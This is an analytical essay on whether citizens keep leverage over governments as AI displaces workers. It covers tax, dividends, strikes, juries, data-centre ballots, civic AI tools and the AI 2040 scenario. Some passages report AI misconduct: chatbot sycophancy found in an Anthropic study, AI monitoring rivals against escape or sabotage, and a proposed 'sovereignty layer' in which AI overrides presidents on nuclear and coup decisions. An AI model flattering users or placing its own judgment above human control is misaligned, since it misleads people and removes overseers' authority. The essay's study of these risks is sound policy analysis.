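Laura Paler's *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013) examined the same question in Blora, a district in Central Java, Indonesia. Paler ran a public awareness campaign about the district budget with 1,863 people, drawing some people's attention to the taxes they paid and others' to the money the district received from outside. People in the tax group were more willing to monitor the government and act against incumbent politicians. Information about how the district spent its money narrowed the gap between the groups, which suggests that openness about spending can partly make up for the absence of taxes.

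However, de la Cuesta and colleagues reported in 2021 that people in six experiments in Ghana and Uganda were about as ready to demand accountability for oil money and foreign aid as for taxes. None of these researchers could test what happens when people who have paid tax all their lives stop paying it. People who depend on an AI dividend for their whole income might watch the government more closely than taxpayers do now.

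Wanting a say also does not guarantee getting one. The experiments measured what citizens did, but a town hall meeting has little effect if officials can ignore it. Taxation gives citizens leverage because the government needs the money, and an awareness campaign could not replace that leverage.

### When the state supports its citizens

Sharing AI wealth broadly is meant to protect people who can no longer earn a living. Kulveit and colleagues warn that it can also produce a "shifted burden", in which people fix one failing institution by relying more on another that may fail for the same reasons.

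Suppose a household earns $50,000 and pays $12,000 in tax. The state loses money if the household emigrates or stops working. If the household instead lives on a $30,000 payment from the state, the state saves money if the household leaves. The payment makes the household less dependent on employers, but it also gives the household a new reason to keep quiet, because an official who can stop the payment can take away its whole income.

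Redistribution is still justified, because without it people who have no wages or savings would be destitute. A government could reduce the danger by making payments automatic and unconditional, or by giving people assets of their own, but somebody has to enforce those rules against the government.

Kulveit and colleagues see the same pattern elsewhere. If people ask the state to protect them from manipulative AI-made media, the state gains power over what they read and watch. If they give voters more power to check the state, anyone who can manipulate voters gains more influence over it. Each remedy depends on some other part of society still serving people well.

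### AI that assists workers

One response is to try to keep people useful so that they keep their leverage. Drago and Laine want developers to favour AI that helps people work rather than AI that replaces them, and later to give everyone AI that serves their interests.

There is some sign that the difference matters. Digital Watch's *Preventing Jobless Growth* (2026) reports that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson told a panel at Davos that employment among workers aged 22 to 26 had fallen by 13% in occupations exposed to AI, but had grown where people used AI to assist them. The contrast may partly reflect which jobs were easier to automate. If so, redesigning the software would not have saved the jobs that disappeared.

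Nobody has to pay extra to keep a person in the job while a person with AI does better work than AI alone. Once AI does better by itself, a company that keeps the person has higher costs or worse work, and it will pass the cost on to customers, shareholders or a government that subsidises the arrangement. The worker's leverage also fades at that point, because the company could carry on without the worker and save money.

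Personal AI systems may not restore the power to withhold work. Fisher considers a designer who today might leave a large company and build a better product. Once AI does the designing, the company no longer needs the designer's talent, and it can get better results than the designer's own AI because it can buy far more computing power.

### Jobs that a strike can stop

Workers can also use the leverage they still have to protect their jobs. In October 2024, about 45,000 dockworkers on the American east and Gulf coasts struck for three days. They won a pay rise of about 62% over six years and a final contract that rules out fully automated terminals until 2030.

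Fisher objects that holding back port automation makes American ports less efficient and raises costs for everyone, while China has almost fully automated its own. But it also preserves the dockworkers' leverage, because a port without the machines cannot unload ships during a strike. A law requiring the port to employ people beside machines that could do all the work would protect the dockworkers' wages but not their leverage, because the port could keep running without them.

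Gene Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama, wants governments to create enough work for everyone. In *On AI*, Sperling (2026) argues that plans for equal payments treat permanent unemployment as something to cope with and could use up the money needed to create jobs. He favours new work in care and in helping people who need a second chance. He also thinks full employment gives workers power, because they can refuse a bad job if they can easily find another.

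Sperling cites the job programmes of the 1930s. President Franklin Roosevelt's aides told him that sending cheques to the unemployed could cost much less than employing them, because workers in the programmes needed transport, food, housing and supervisors. Roosevelt chose jobs anyway because he believed that people wanted to contribute and that taxpayers would support a system in which others did their part. Sperling adds that participants in one of these programmes, the Civilian Conservation Corps, lived longer and earned 4.6% more over their lives. But they had decades of work ahead of them in an economy that needed workers, so the earnings gain may not carry over to an automated economy.

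Taxpayers would pay for the new jobs. Five million jobs at $60,000 each, including supervision, would cost $300 billion a year, about 1% of American GDP. That is affordable, but the programme would have to be much larger if far more people lost work.

These government jobs would strengthen workers against private employers, who would have to match the pay and conditions on offer. They would give workers less leverage over the government itself. If the government hires people mainly to keep them occupied, a strike saves it their wages. Care workers would have more leverage because a strike would immediately harm the people they look after, but only as long as machines can't do their work and the government still cares what patients and their families think.

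### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

Keeping people in the army, the police and the civil service would protect the kind of power to refuse orders that stopped the Moscow coup. Fisher explains why such refusals matter but does not propose a minimum number of human staff. Fisher argues that the United States must automate its forces to keep up with China, and wants government AI to have the same duty as soldiers to refuse unconstitutional orders.

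A story in Fisher's own book shows how this could fail. A general complains that the AI keeps refusing orders as unethical, and the company that makes it, anxious to keep the contract, lets the few people with access retrain it to obey. No general could do the same overnight with 10,000 reluctant soldiers. So a rule about what AI may refuse protects people only if somebody outside the chain of command controls the training.

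A staffing rule would cost more. Keeping 200,000 soldiers whom machines could replace, at $100,000 each, would cost $20 billion a year, and might leave the country with a weaker army than a rival without such a rule. The soldiers' leverage would depend on what the machines could do without them. If a commander could send out drones without them, their refusal would barely slow an attack on the parliament.

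A cheaper version would make the drones unusable inside the country unless officers from several separate units agreed. A few hundred people might then hold as much power to refuse as an army once did. But a leader planning a coup would try to fill those posts with loyalists, which is easier than filling a whole army with them. The officers would therefore need protection from dismissal, and someone other than the leader would have to choose them.

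### Rights that are hard to repeal

The jury is an old example of a role that the law keeps for ordinary people. In 1670 jurors in London refused to convict the Quaker William Penn for preaching in the street, and the judge fined them and jailed those who would not pay. One of them, Edward Bushell, challenged his imprisonment, and a higher court ruled that judges could not punish jurors for their verdict.

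Juries have leverage in the cases that require them, because the state cannot convict without them or replace them when they refuse. They keep this leverage even though they are slow and expensive and an AI might well reach the right verdict more often. A clerk who signs off an AI's decisions has neither advantage. Lawmakers who want a legally required role to carry leverage would need to ensure that nothing can happen until the person agrees, and that nobody can replace or punish the person for refusing.

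The same features make such roles tempting to cut. In December 2025 the British government proposed ending jury trials in England and Wales for cases likely to bring a sentence of three years or less, citing a large backlog. A much faster alternative would strengthen the argument for cutting them.

Constitutions can make rights harder to remove. Germany's forbids any amendment that would affect its principles of human dignity and democracy. A government that wanted to abolish those principles would have to break the constitution openly, which would warn people. They would still need some way to stop it, so a constitutional right works best if it protects a form of leverage, such as striking or sitting on a jury, while people still have it.

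### The data-centre votes of November 2026

American voters used their local leverage over data centres on 3 November 2026, siding with limits in 40 of 41 local contests, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres, including five complete bans and 12 partial ones, and defeated 13 that favoured them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement.

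Betz (2026) reported in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* that the contests over data centres took place in ten states, and that voters worried about electricity costs and local control. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, adds concerns about water and pollution, and notes that citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures. People who did not work for AI companies had organised to withhold local approval for data centres, which the companies needed.

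Mahoney overstates the results in writing that voters everywhere except Harwood banned data centres or halted every planned project. Nine of the 40 results were non-binding, and three imposed only a six-month pause. Other measures left room for negotiation. Grove City, Ohio, will require voter approval for any development that covers more than 50 acres, draws more than 20 megawatts or uses more than half a million gallons of water a day. Perry, also in Ohio, will require developers of the largest data centres to offer the community financial guarantees if they want certain tax breaks. These rules may give residents more bargaining power than a ban, because companies have a reason to offer residents something.

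The results are a poor guide to national opinion, since most places never held a vote and opponents were more likely to force one where feeling was already strong. They are also a poor guide to what people think about losing influence to AI, because someone who uses chatbots can still vote against a data centre over electricity bills.

A company doesn't need every town to agree, either. If 900 of 1,000 towns with suitable sites refuse, it can still build in the other 100, though it may have to pay them more. Towns would have to coordinate across states, and perhaps across countries, to have real control over the growth of AI, and each would be tempted to accept the jobs and tax revenue its neighbours had turned down.

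State governments can often overrule local ones as well. In November 2014, voters in Denton, Texas, banned fracking for oil and gas within the city. The following May, Texas passed a law barring cities from imposing such bans, and Denton repealed its ban a month later. A state that expected to depend on taxes from AI would have a strong reason to stop cities from banning data centres.

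## AI tools that help citizens watch and influence government

Civic oversight tools are AI systems that help citizens, journalists, courts or legislatures check and influence those in power. For example, they could help residents who vote on a data centre judge how it would affect their electricity bills, air and water, since much of the evidence is technical. Unlike a strike or a refused permit, these tools don't withhold anything a government needs, so they change a decision only if someone with authority acts on what they produce.

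| What the tool does | What it works on | What must happen for a decision to change | Where the process usually stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks claims and records | Speeches, permits, official data | Voters or journalists press an official to correct the error | People learn the truth but cannot force a correction |
| Audits spending and legislation | Expense claims, contracts, bills, votes | An auditor, prosecutor or legislature follows up | Nobody follows up, or the records stay secret |
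| Finds common ground | The opinions of many people | Officials adopt the shared position | Officials receive a report and promise to consider it |
| Forecasts the effects of policies | Draft laws and economic data | Legislators read the forecast and amend the bill | Legislators vote first, or prefer a friendlier forecast |
| Represents a person | One person's views and instructions | Officials accept the delegate's word as the person's own | Officials need not deal with the delegate, or it misstates the person's view |

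### Checking claims, auditing spending and forecasting

*EJAI* (2026) tested a tool that combines maps, local testimony, documents and AI explanations to help people assess the environmental effects of data centres. Participants could ask the AI about anything they did not understand. Without it, one could not work out the zoning acronyms in residents' testimony, and another did not know what particulate matter was. Participants rarely relied on a single source, and some checked the AI's claims more carefully than the figures on the map. This is mildly encouraging, given how readily people accept a machine's advice in other settings. One participant wanted developers to sign benefit agreements so that the community would not pay for damage to its infrastructure, but a developer can refuse even if the recommendation is well argued.

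The economist Lionel Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, expects citizens to use AI agents to check politicians' statements against the evidence and their past statements. Politicians would have more reason to avoid dubious claims if they knew that anyone could check them within seconds. Page cites an experiment with about 3,000 people in which using AI to investigate political questions improved people's ability to tell true information from false about as much as an ordinary internet search did. Search engines have offered similar help for more than 25 years, so better-informed voters may not be enough to make politicians more careful.

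Page's example of automated auditing is *Operação Serenata de Amor*, a project activists launched in Brazil in 2016. Their software, Rosie, flags suspicious expense claims by members of Congress and publishes them. The activists reported hundreds of claims to the lower house, and some members repaid money, but the activists had no power to order repayment.

An audit can also fail because the records are incomplete. In 2009 the *Daily Telegraph* obtained the uncensored expense claims of British members of Parliament. Hundreds of members repaid money, several went to prison, and Parliament handed control of its expenses to an independent body. When Parliament released its own version of the claims a few weeks after the leak, officials had blacked out the addresses, which hid how some members had switched their official second home from one property to another to claim more. An AI tool could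 not have found that abuse using only the official files.

Similar tools can examine how legislators vote. CalMatters, a Californian news organisation, runs a database of state legislators' speeches, votes and donations, and uses AI to suggest stories to reporters. In 2024 it found that Democratic legislators had voted "no" less than 1% of the time since 2017. They often let a bill fail by not voting, which leaves voters unsure where they stood. The database lets voters see this pattern but doesn't require legislators to change it.

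Forecasts are more likely to influence decisions when the law requires them. The US Congressional Budget Office must estimate the cost of most bills that committees approve. Even so, in May 2017 the House of Representatives passed a health care bill before the office had finished its estimate for the final version. Three weeks later the office projected that the bill would leave 23 million more people uninsured by 2026. The Senate's own attempts to pass a bill failed in July. The forecast may have contributed to that failure, but only because a second chamber still had to vote.

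AI could let a small charity forecast a policy's effects, which once took a team of economists. Its opponents could do the same using assumptions that suit them, and legislators could cite whichever forecast they liked. A public record of each forecaster's past accuracy would make such selective citation harder, though many policies take years to show their effects.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-known tool for finding common ground is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers tested in 2023. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named it after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. It works like this:

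1. About five people each write a short opinion in private on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a number of possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system holds a simulated election with these predicted rankings and shows people the leading drafts.
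5. People rank those drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system then drafts and ranks revised statements in the same way, and people vote again.

The voting rule can favour a compromise that few people rank first. Suppose five people are choosing between drafts that would lower the voting age now, try a lower age in local elections, or keep the age at 18. Two want to lower it now, two want to keep it at 18, and all four rank the trial second. The fifth ranks the trial first. The trial would come last if only first choices counted, but it wins under this rule because it beats each of the other drafts by three votes to two in a direct comparison. The rule also stops several nearly identical drafts from splitting the vote.

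The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, most of them recruited through an online platform for paid research. To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six, made one member of each group the mediator, and paid mediators a bonus for writing statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, but participants still endorsed them more after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries of the group's opinions.

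The machine did modestly better than amateur mediators, who had no chance to revise their statements after criticism. Its larger advantage is that it writes a statement in seconds, while a person needs several minutes.

The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues found that the gap between the shares of a group on each side of an issue widened by about eight percentage points after the discussion. The gap didn't change in groups whose members only read one another's opinions. Groups seemed to converge similarly when a human mediator's statement won, so the mediation may have mattered more than the machine.

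Minorities made up 29% of each group on average. Their views received 29% of the weight in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. People's opinions still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

Tessler and colleagues then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Over three weekly sessions, support for making it easier to enter the country as an asylum seeker rose from 39% to 51%, while opinions on Brexit did not change. The assembly heard no experts, and the machine does not check facts, so a group with mistaken opinions could endorse a mistaken statement.

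The experiment tested whether people could agree, but nobody in government had to act on what they agreed. The assembly met in April and May 2023, and that July Parliament passed a law to detain and remove people who arrived without permission.

The AI's predictions of each person's preferences also act as votes, so mistakes can distort the result. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, warn that these predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. They want participants to be able to see and correct the predictions.

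They also propose a way to include far more people. A thousand residents could form 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and finally among the ten groups. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, which is easier than checking whether a single summary of 1,000 opinions has invented some of them. But each level can also leave out minority views. If one person at every table holds the same unusual view and every table's statement omits it, the second round will not include a view held by 100 residents.

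Agreement may not be the right aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites a critic, Volpe, who argues that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. Other critics fear that these tools turn political conflicts into technical problems. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement in terms that both sides accept as fair. That answers the objection about wording, but a group with a serious grievance may still do better to keep pressing it than to endorse a compromise that no official has promised to honour.

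### What officials did with the public's answers

Governments have since used AI in consultations where officials could act on the results. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 of the about 150,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding county took part in a month-long online discussion of the area's future. They submitted some 4,000 ideas and cast more than a million votes on them. An AI tool from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, sorted the results into 12 topics and 70 subtopics.

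Eight groups of volunteers combined this material with their own ideas. According to Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), the resulting nine priorities went to the county's governing body on 30 April 2026. They include a larger convention centre, a universal childcare system and a consistent story about the region. This merging makes it hard to tell how much the residents' votes determined the list.

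Those votes could have more effect on land use. The Warren County Planning Commission's *Summer 2026 Newsletter* (2026) reports that staff have re-sorted all the votes into the categories of a new comprehensive plan, which guides zoning decisions. They planned more meetings and surveys for the rest of 2026 and expected to finish the plan by the end of 2027, nearly three years after residents voted.

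California first used its state platform, Engaged California, after the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. Engaged California's *LA aligns on recovery plans* reports that experts used generative AI to turn 1,289 comments into 19 policy options. Residents cast 3,977 votes, or about 209 per option. Burying power lines was the most popular priority, with 92% average support.

In the newspaper article *Can California's new online platform help rebuild democracy?*, Marino and Weinberg report that more than 900 people took part and that moderators had to deal with fewer than 5% of posts. They also write that the residents' plan is visibly shaping decisions, such as putting utilities underground. However, Engaged California's list of official responses includes an order to speed up that work which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in March 2025, months before residents finished their plan. The order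 therefore can't have been a response to the plan. A recommendation that officials had opposed and then carried out would be better evidence of influence.

Marino runs the state office responsible for the platform, and Weinberg helped design it. Weinberg's *The Promise and Potential of Engaged California* (2025) assesses the Los Angeles pilot favourably, and he wrote it for the Carnegie Endowment, a partner in the programme. Both men say outside scholars evaluate each exercise, and those evaluations deserve more weight than the men's own accounts.

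In May 2026 California invited every resident to use the platform to discuss AI. The state began with an open survey, then held video discussions among a random, representative group. The California Governor's Office (2026) said the results would help inform all work under Newsom's recent executive order on AI. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three most popular themes: making AI companies answer for the harm they cause, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely.

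The report came out on 13 October, and its recommendations will "help guide" policy. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor is not required to follow them or to explain why not.

Using AI to help run a consultation about AI may also skew who takes part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people, especially those sceptical of AI, were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would help run it. The people who stay away could be those with the strongest objections to AI.

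People who do take part often like the experience. *Lost in Translation* (2025) describes a 2023 trial in which groups of 75 used AI to deliberate, and more than 80% of participants felt "more heard" than in an ordinary online chat. But politicians can make people feel heard without changing any policy, and a public that feels heard may put less pressure on them.

### AI delegates and people who rely on AI's judgement

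The Habermas Machine speeds up the mediator's work, but people still have to read, write and come back for the next round. *Habermolt* (2026) therefore proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. Having a say in 200 official decisions a year, at an hour each, would take a household five working weeks. Instructing an AI representative might take only a few minutes.

An AI delegate can influence a decision only if it represents the person correctly and officials accept what it says and act on it. A consultation can accept a comment drafted by AI, but a tax office or a landlord need not negotiate with an AI. The delegate can also misrepresent the person. *Who's in Charge?* describes a hypothetical person who values a forest and knows that a development would destroy it, but has no time to write to the planners. An AI drafts the comment and misstates the person's position.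 The planners receive the wrong view, even though the person still knows the facts and is still able to write a letter.

*Who's in Charge?* calls this situational disempowerment. It defines people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not match their values. Relying on AI does not count by itself, nor does losing a skill, unless the person needs that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values.

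The researchers, from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They could seldom tell from a transcript what a person truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They found severe potential for distorting someone's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300). The usual cause was the AI enthusiastically confirming what the user already believed, rather than making things up.

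They also found signs that some users had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it (0.048% of conversations) or had taken an action that did not match their values (0.018%). These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following an AI's advice may never tell it. The AI classifier's ratings were also only approximate. More than 95% fell within one step of a human's rating, but on a four-step scale that is a lenient test.

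Politics seems to be riskier than average. About 5% of conversations about society and culture had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. The society and culture category covers much more than politics, and these figures measure potential rather than actual harm. But a citizen who asks an AI whether a minister is corrupt is much like the users in the study who wanted their suspicions confirmed.

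Page's hopeful scenario depends on competition and transparency to keep AI systems loyal to their users. Competition may not help, because users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. A company that trains its AI to win approval could end up with one that flatters people's political beliefs, and a more candid rival might lose customers. Citizens might do better to use a tool that shows its sources, as *EJAI* does, and to judge it by its record of accuracy.

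### When both sides have the tools

Page mainly argues that expertise used to be expensive, which favoured institutions that could pay for it. If AI makes expertise cheap for everyone, the people who had the least access to it benefit most. For example, a tenants' group that could never afford a planning lawyer would get something close to one, while a developer that already had several would gain less.

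In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), the political scientist David Altman considers how organised groups could use the same technology in citizens' initiatives, which let people put a law to a public vote if they collect enough signatures. The work involved has limited how often people try this, but AI can draft the law, find likely supporters and write a different message for each of them. Altman imagines a European country in 2029 where a mass deportation law passes with 58% of the vote after a secretly funded AI model does all this and thousands of fake personas argue for the law online.

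This story is fiction, and some of Altman's real examples are weak. The Brexit vote of 2016, for instance, came years before AI could generate convincing text on demand. But organised groups have flooded consultations before. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over the rest. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 8.5 million from a campaign for repeal that broadband companies had paid for and 7.7 million from a single student who opposed it. Many of the fakes repeated the same text, which made them easier to detect, but AI can word each comment differently.

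When the number of comments matters, cheaper writing helps lobby groups more than honest citizens. Suppose a convincing comment used to take an hour of somebody's time, worth $20, and AI now writes one for a cent. A lobby group with $10,000 could once buy 500 comments and can now buy a million, while an honest citizen saves time but still has only one opinion to submit.

The number of people taking part matters less when the task is to find an error. If a single resident finds that a developer has understated a site's water use, a million fake comments do not change the figure. Cheap expertise should therefore favour scattered citizens in auditing and fact-checking, and organised groups in consultations that count responses. Governments can reduce the organised groups' advantage by verifying who is taking part or, as California did in June, by choosing some participants at random. Random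 selection from real residents excludes people a lobby group has invented.

Altman proposes watermarks on AI-made content, AI platforms that serve the public interest, and independent audits of algorithms. Watermarks would do little against a group that runs a freely available model on its own computers and doesn't watermark the output.

The state can use the same tools to watch citizens. Page notes that East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, used about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants to watch 16 million people, or roughly one for every 60 people. With AI, a state could watch everyone for a fraction of the cost. Page also cites a study of Chinese government purchases, which found that local unrest increased demand for facial recognition. A government that can read its citizens' messages learns far more about them than they can learn about it from its published accounts.

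Kulveit and colleagues see a risk in giving voters more power, because a culture manipulated by AI would then influence the state more directly. More direct democracy carries the same risk. Representatives, courts and slow procedures frustrate voters, but they also give people time to discover that they were misled.

Nevada shows how a delay can work. Citizens there can amend the state constitution only if voters approve the change at two general elections in a row. In 2022 about 53% approved a new voting system for the state, and in 2024 about 53% rejected it. Nothing suggests that manipulation explains the first result, but the rule gave voters two more years to think. Such a delay would help less against an influence that lasted for decades.

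### What a tool needs to change a decision

A civic oversight tool needs to be independent of the body it checks. Rosie's creators did not work for Brazil's Congress, so Congress couldn't tell them to stop. Engaged California belongs to the state, so the governor's administration chooses the questions, runs the discussion and announces the results. Independence from AI companies matters too, especially when the subject is AI. The Habermas Machine and the tool that sorted Bowling Green's ideas both came from parts of Google. The same concern applies to the independent evaluators who now work inside some AI companies.

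These tools also need government records, so people outside government need a legal right to them. Rosie worked only because Brazil publishes its legislators' expense claims in a form that software can read. As AI makes embarrassing discoveries more common, officials will have more reason to publish less or black out revealing details. A right to records is therefore more secure if a court or an independent commissioner can order their release.

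Finally, officials need a legal duty to respond. Ireland came close to this when it set up a citizens' assembly in 2016. The assembly's 99 citizens could only make recommendations, but parliament's resolution committed the government to answer every one and, if it accepted one that required a referendum, to say when it would hold the vote. The assembly recommended liberalising the country's abortion law, and in 2018 two-thirds of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban.

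American agencies must already respond to significant objections when they make regulations, and courts can block a rule if they don't. A single good argument counts for more than many copies of a slogan, which helps protect the process from floods of comments. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended a federal plan to reduce air pollution across state lines because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably not responded adequately to a concern raised in the comments. The challengers were several states, pipeline companies and other industrial firms with experienced lawyers. With AI, a residents' group could write an equally good objection, but it would still need money to sue the agency.

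## What the AI 2040 plan would do with an extra decade

Unlike most calls for a slower transition, *AI 2040* describes what a government should do with each of the extra years. The AI Futures Project, a research non-profit, published it in July 2026. It presents a proposal, Plan A, as a story that runs from the present to 2040. The group's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or a permanent concentration of power, and Plan A is what the group would like to happen instead.

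In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to delay superintelligence until 2040. Without the agreement, it would have arrived in 2030. Each country can inspect the other's AI data centres and, if the agreement collapses, destroy the computing power the other has added since signing it.

AI 2040 recommends the agreement but only predicts its effects. It therefore expects the job losses in its story even if governments take its advice.

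### The decade in figures

Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, explained the story in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it, did the same in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. In outline:

| Year | AI | Economy and politics |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–28 | AI agents do more work but still need people to manage them | Congress passes a minor transparency law, and AI dominates the 2028 election |
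| 2029 | The US and China agree to slow down | |
| 2032–33 | Both countries raise the limit on AI's abilities in step | Output grows by 50% to 85% a year, and a citizens' dividend begins |
| Mid-2030s | AI matches top human experts, and governments pause it there | Governments limit growth to about one doubling a year |
| 2036–37 | The pause continues | 8% of Americans have jobs |
| 2040 | People hand AI the final say over nuclear weapons and similar powers, and superintelligence follows | People still make everyday policy |

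The growth comes from a workforce of AIs that can do any expert's job. This workforce grows as fast as factories can make chips and robots, which Kokotajlo estimates at one or two doublings a year. If AI starts out doing as much work as 1% of the human workforce and doubles every year, it will match the human workforce in less than seven years. From then on, the economy will grow almost as fast as the AI workforce.

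In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, governments limit growth to roughly one doubling of output a year, and growth takes a few years to reach that limit. Some summaries wrongly say that output roughly doubles every year. A footnote has world output rising about 200-fold during the 2030s, which is consistent with a slower start. For example, if output grew by 50% in 2032 and 85% in 2033, then doubled in each of the next six years, it would end up about 178 times as large, compared with 1,024 times after ten full doublings.

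In the story, the share of people in work falls from about 62% in 2027 to 8% within a decade, so about seven in every eight jobs disappear. The starting share is 62% because many others are retired, studying or looking after family.

The dividend figures are harder to reconcile. Alexander gives $25,000 per person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, both adjusted for falling prices. The dividend would therefore rise 64-fold in two years, while the economy could at most quadruple. American output per person is now about $90,000. If it grew at the rates above from 2032, it would reach about $1 million in 2035, which is less than the dividend. The two sets of figures almost certainly use different measures of prices. Alexander explains that the plan ties the dividend to computing power because most other goods become extremely cheap. People could buy vast amounts of whatever machines make, but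 they would still have to outbid one another for a house in central London.

Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* calls the modelling choices behind this growth aggressive. They remove most of the frictions that slow a technology's spread, and they treat work that people prefer humans to do as a negligible part of output. The 50% growth in 2032 is more than three times the rate that Korinek and colleagues project for 2030 in their extreme scenario. Slower growth would probably let people keep their jobs longer, but it would also leave less money for the dividend.

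### Public research and dozens of AI companies

Plan A has four principles: buy time, make AI research public, spread AI widely, and keep progress reversible. Companies would have to publish how they train their models, including records of what happens in the data centres used for training, but customers' conversations would stay private. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that companies would reveal everything except the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

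Kokotajlo compares publishing training records to listing the ingredients on food. In one experiment, researchers asked Anthropic's Claude to help choose between a job the user was passionate about and one that paid more. Claude was more likely to favour the better-paid job if it was at Anthropic than if it was at OpenAI. Outsiders can detect such a bias today, but they can't tell whether the company put it there on purpose. With the training records, they could at least look for evidence. If companies managed to block full publication, Kokotajlo would accept independent auditors with access to the same information, though the public would then have to trust the auditors.

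Companies that can read one another's methods and aren't allowed to race ahead end up with similar products. In the plan's scenario, dozens of companies in several countries reach the frontier, so no single firm or president controls most of the world's AI. Kokotajlo admits that a dozen chief executives and three presidents could still act together. He claims only that power would be less concentrated than under the other plans his group considered, not that it would be less concentrated than it is today.

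These measures are better suited to stopping a small group from seizing power than to stopping gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms replace people because their competitors do. Having dozens of companies sell equally good AI could prevent a monopoly, but it would also lower the price of AI and offer every employer the same replacement for its staff, which could speed up the loss of work.

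### A dividend paid from permits

Plan A describes wealth sharing in more detail than any other safeguard. Governments cap total computing power and the number of robots, companies buy and trade permits to own them, and governments pay the proceeds to citizens.

Suppose a robot earns its owner $50,000 a year and costs $10,000 a year to build and run. A company would pay up to $40,000 a year for the permit. If the cost fell to $1,000, the permit would be worth up to $49,000. As AI gets cheaper, a token tax raises less from the same work, but permits can raise more if the limit is tight enough that robots keep earning as much. The permits resemble the taxes on excess profits that economists favour, because their price reflects what scarce machines can earn.

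The Windfall Trust reports that Seb Krier of Google DeepMind doubts that data centre permits alone could pay for a larger welfare state. The permits could also turn the government into a rentier state.

The plan assumes that the payments will last. In Alexander's telling, the electorate votes for the dividend, which is easy to afford. But in many of the years when Alaska paid less than its formula required, it could have afforded the full amount. None of Plan A's four principles protects the dividend from a later government, although the plan includes extensive safeguards against cheating on the agreement between the two countries.

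People elsewhere would have even less say. Alexander describes other countries as observers without a real vote, which follow the rules in exchange for access to AI and a share of the wealth. Their citizens get a smaller dividend than Americans do, which the authors chose for plausibility, according to a comment on *Job less utopia macroeconomics in the age of AGI*.

### Honest advisers and lie detectors

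Plan A also describes several tools for civic oversight. Voters, journalists and politicians consult AI advisers that answer honestly and have a record of good forecasts. Kokotajlo thinks such advisers would make people harder to sway with propaganda and quicker to notice they were losing power. Governments could also agree to ban "superpersuasion", meaning AI that is exceptionally good at changing people's minds, or have AI refuse to help with political advertising.

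Another proposal would limit government surveillance. People's data would stay on their own devices, and an AI auditor could examine it there to answer one permitted question, such as whether the owner is a terrorist, and then delete itself. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, asked whether a president who wanted to be a dictator would respect that limit. Kokotajlo replied that governments already collect a great deal of data and that the tool would only restrict what they did with it. That is true only while the government obeys the restriction, and Rodriguez was asking whether it would.

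In the story, reliable lie detectors arrive in the mid-2030s, and voters press politicians to take tests on what they have done and what they plan to do. Who has to take the test depends on who already has power, and the authors acknowledge that leaders could instead have used the detectors to find and remove potential whistleblowers while refusing to be tested themselves.

The plan specifies the tools but assumes that people in authority will act on what the tools reveal. Alexander acknowledges that the story has America make only good decisions, and writes that the "excuse" for the sudden political will is the AI forecasters. But even an accurate forecast has little effect if legislators can vote without waiting for it, as the House of Representatives did on health care in 2017.

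### Who makes the decisions

The plan largely lacks requirements that humans make decisions. None of the four principles requires a named person to decide a benefit claim or a prison sentence, or to answer for the decision afterwards. People do supervise AI in the story, but the purpose is to stop it from escaping or sabotaging its work. AI systems from rival companies watch one another's work and report anything suspicious to human monitors. Kokotajlo thinks this can succeed while AI is at about human level, because a human expert can still judge whether it did the right thing.

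Under Plan A, governments give AI control over the gravest decisions in 2040, once researchers are very confident that it shares human values. Alexander calls this control the "sovereignty layer". Presidents still run day-to-day policy, but the AI refuses if one of them attempts a coup or tries to launch nuclear missiles for no reason. Plan A would thus end the human control over nuclear weapons that Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024.

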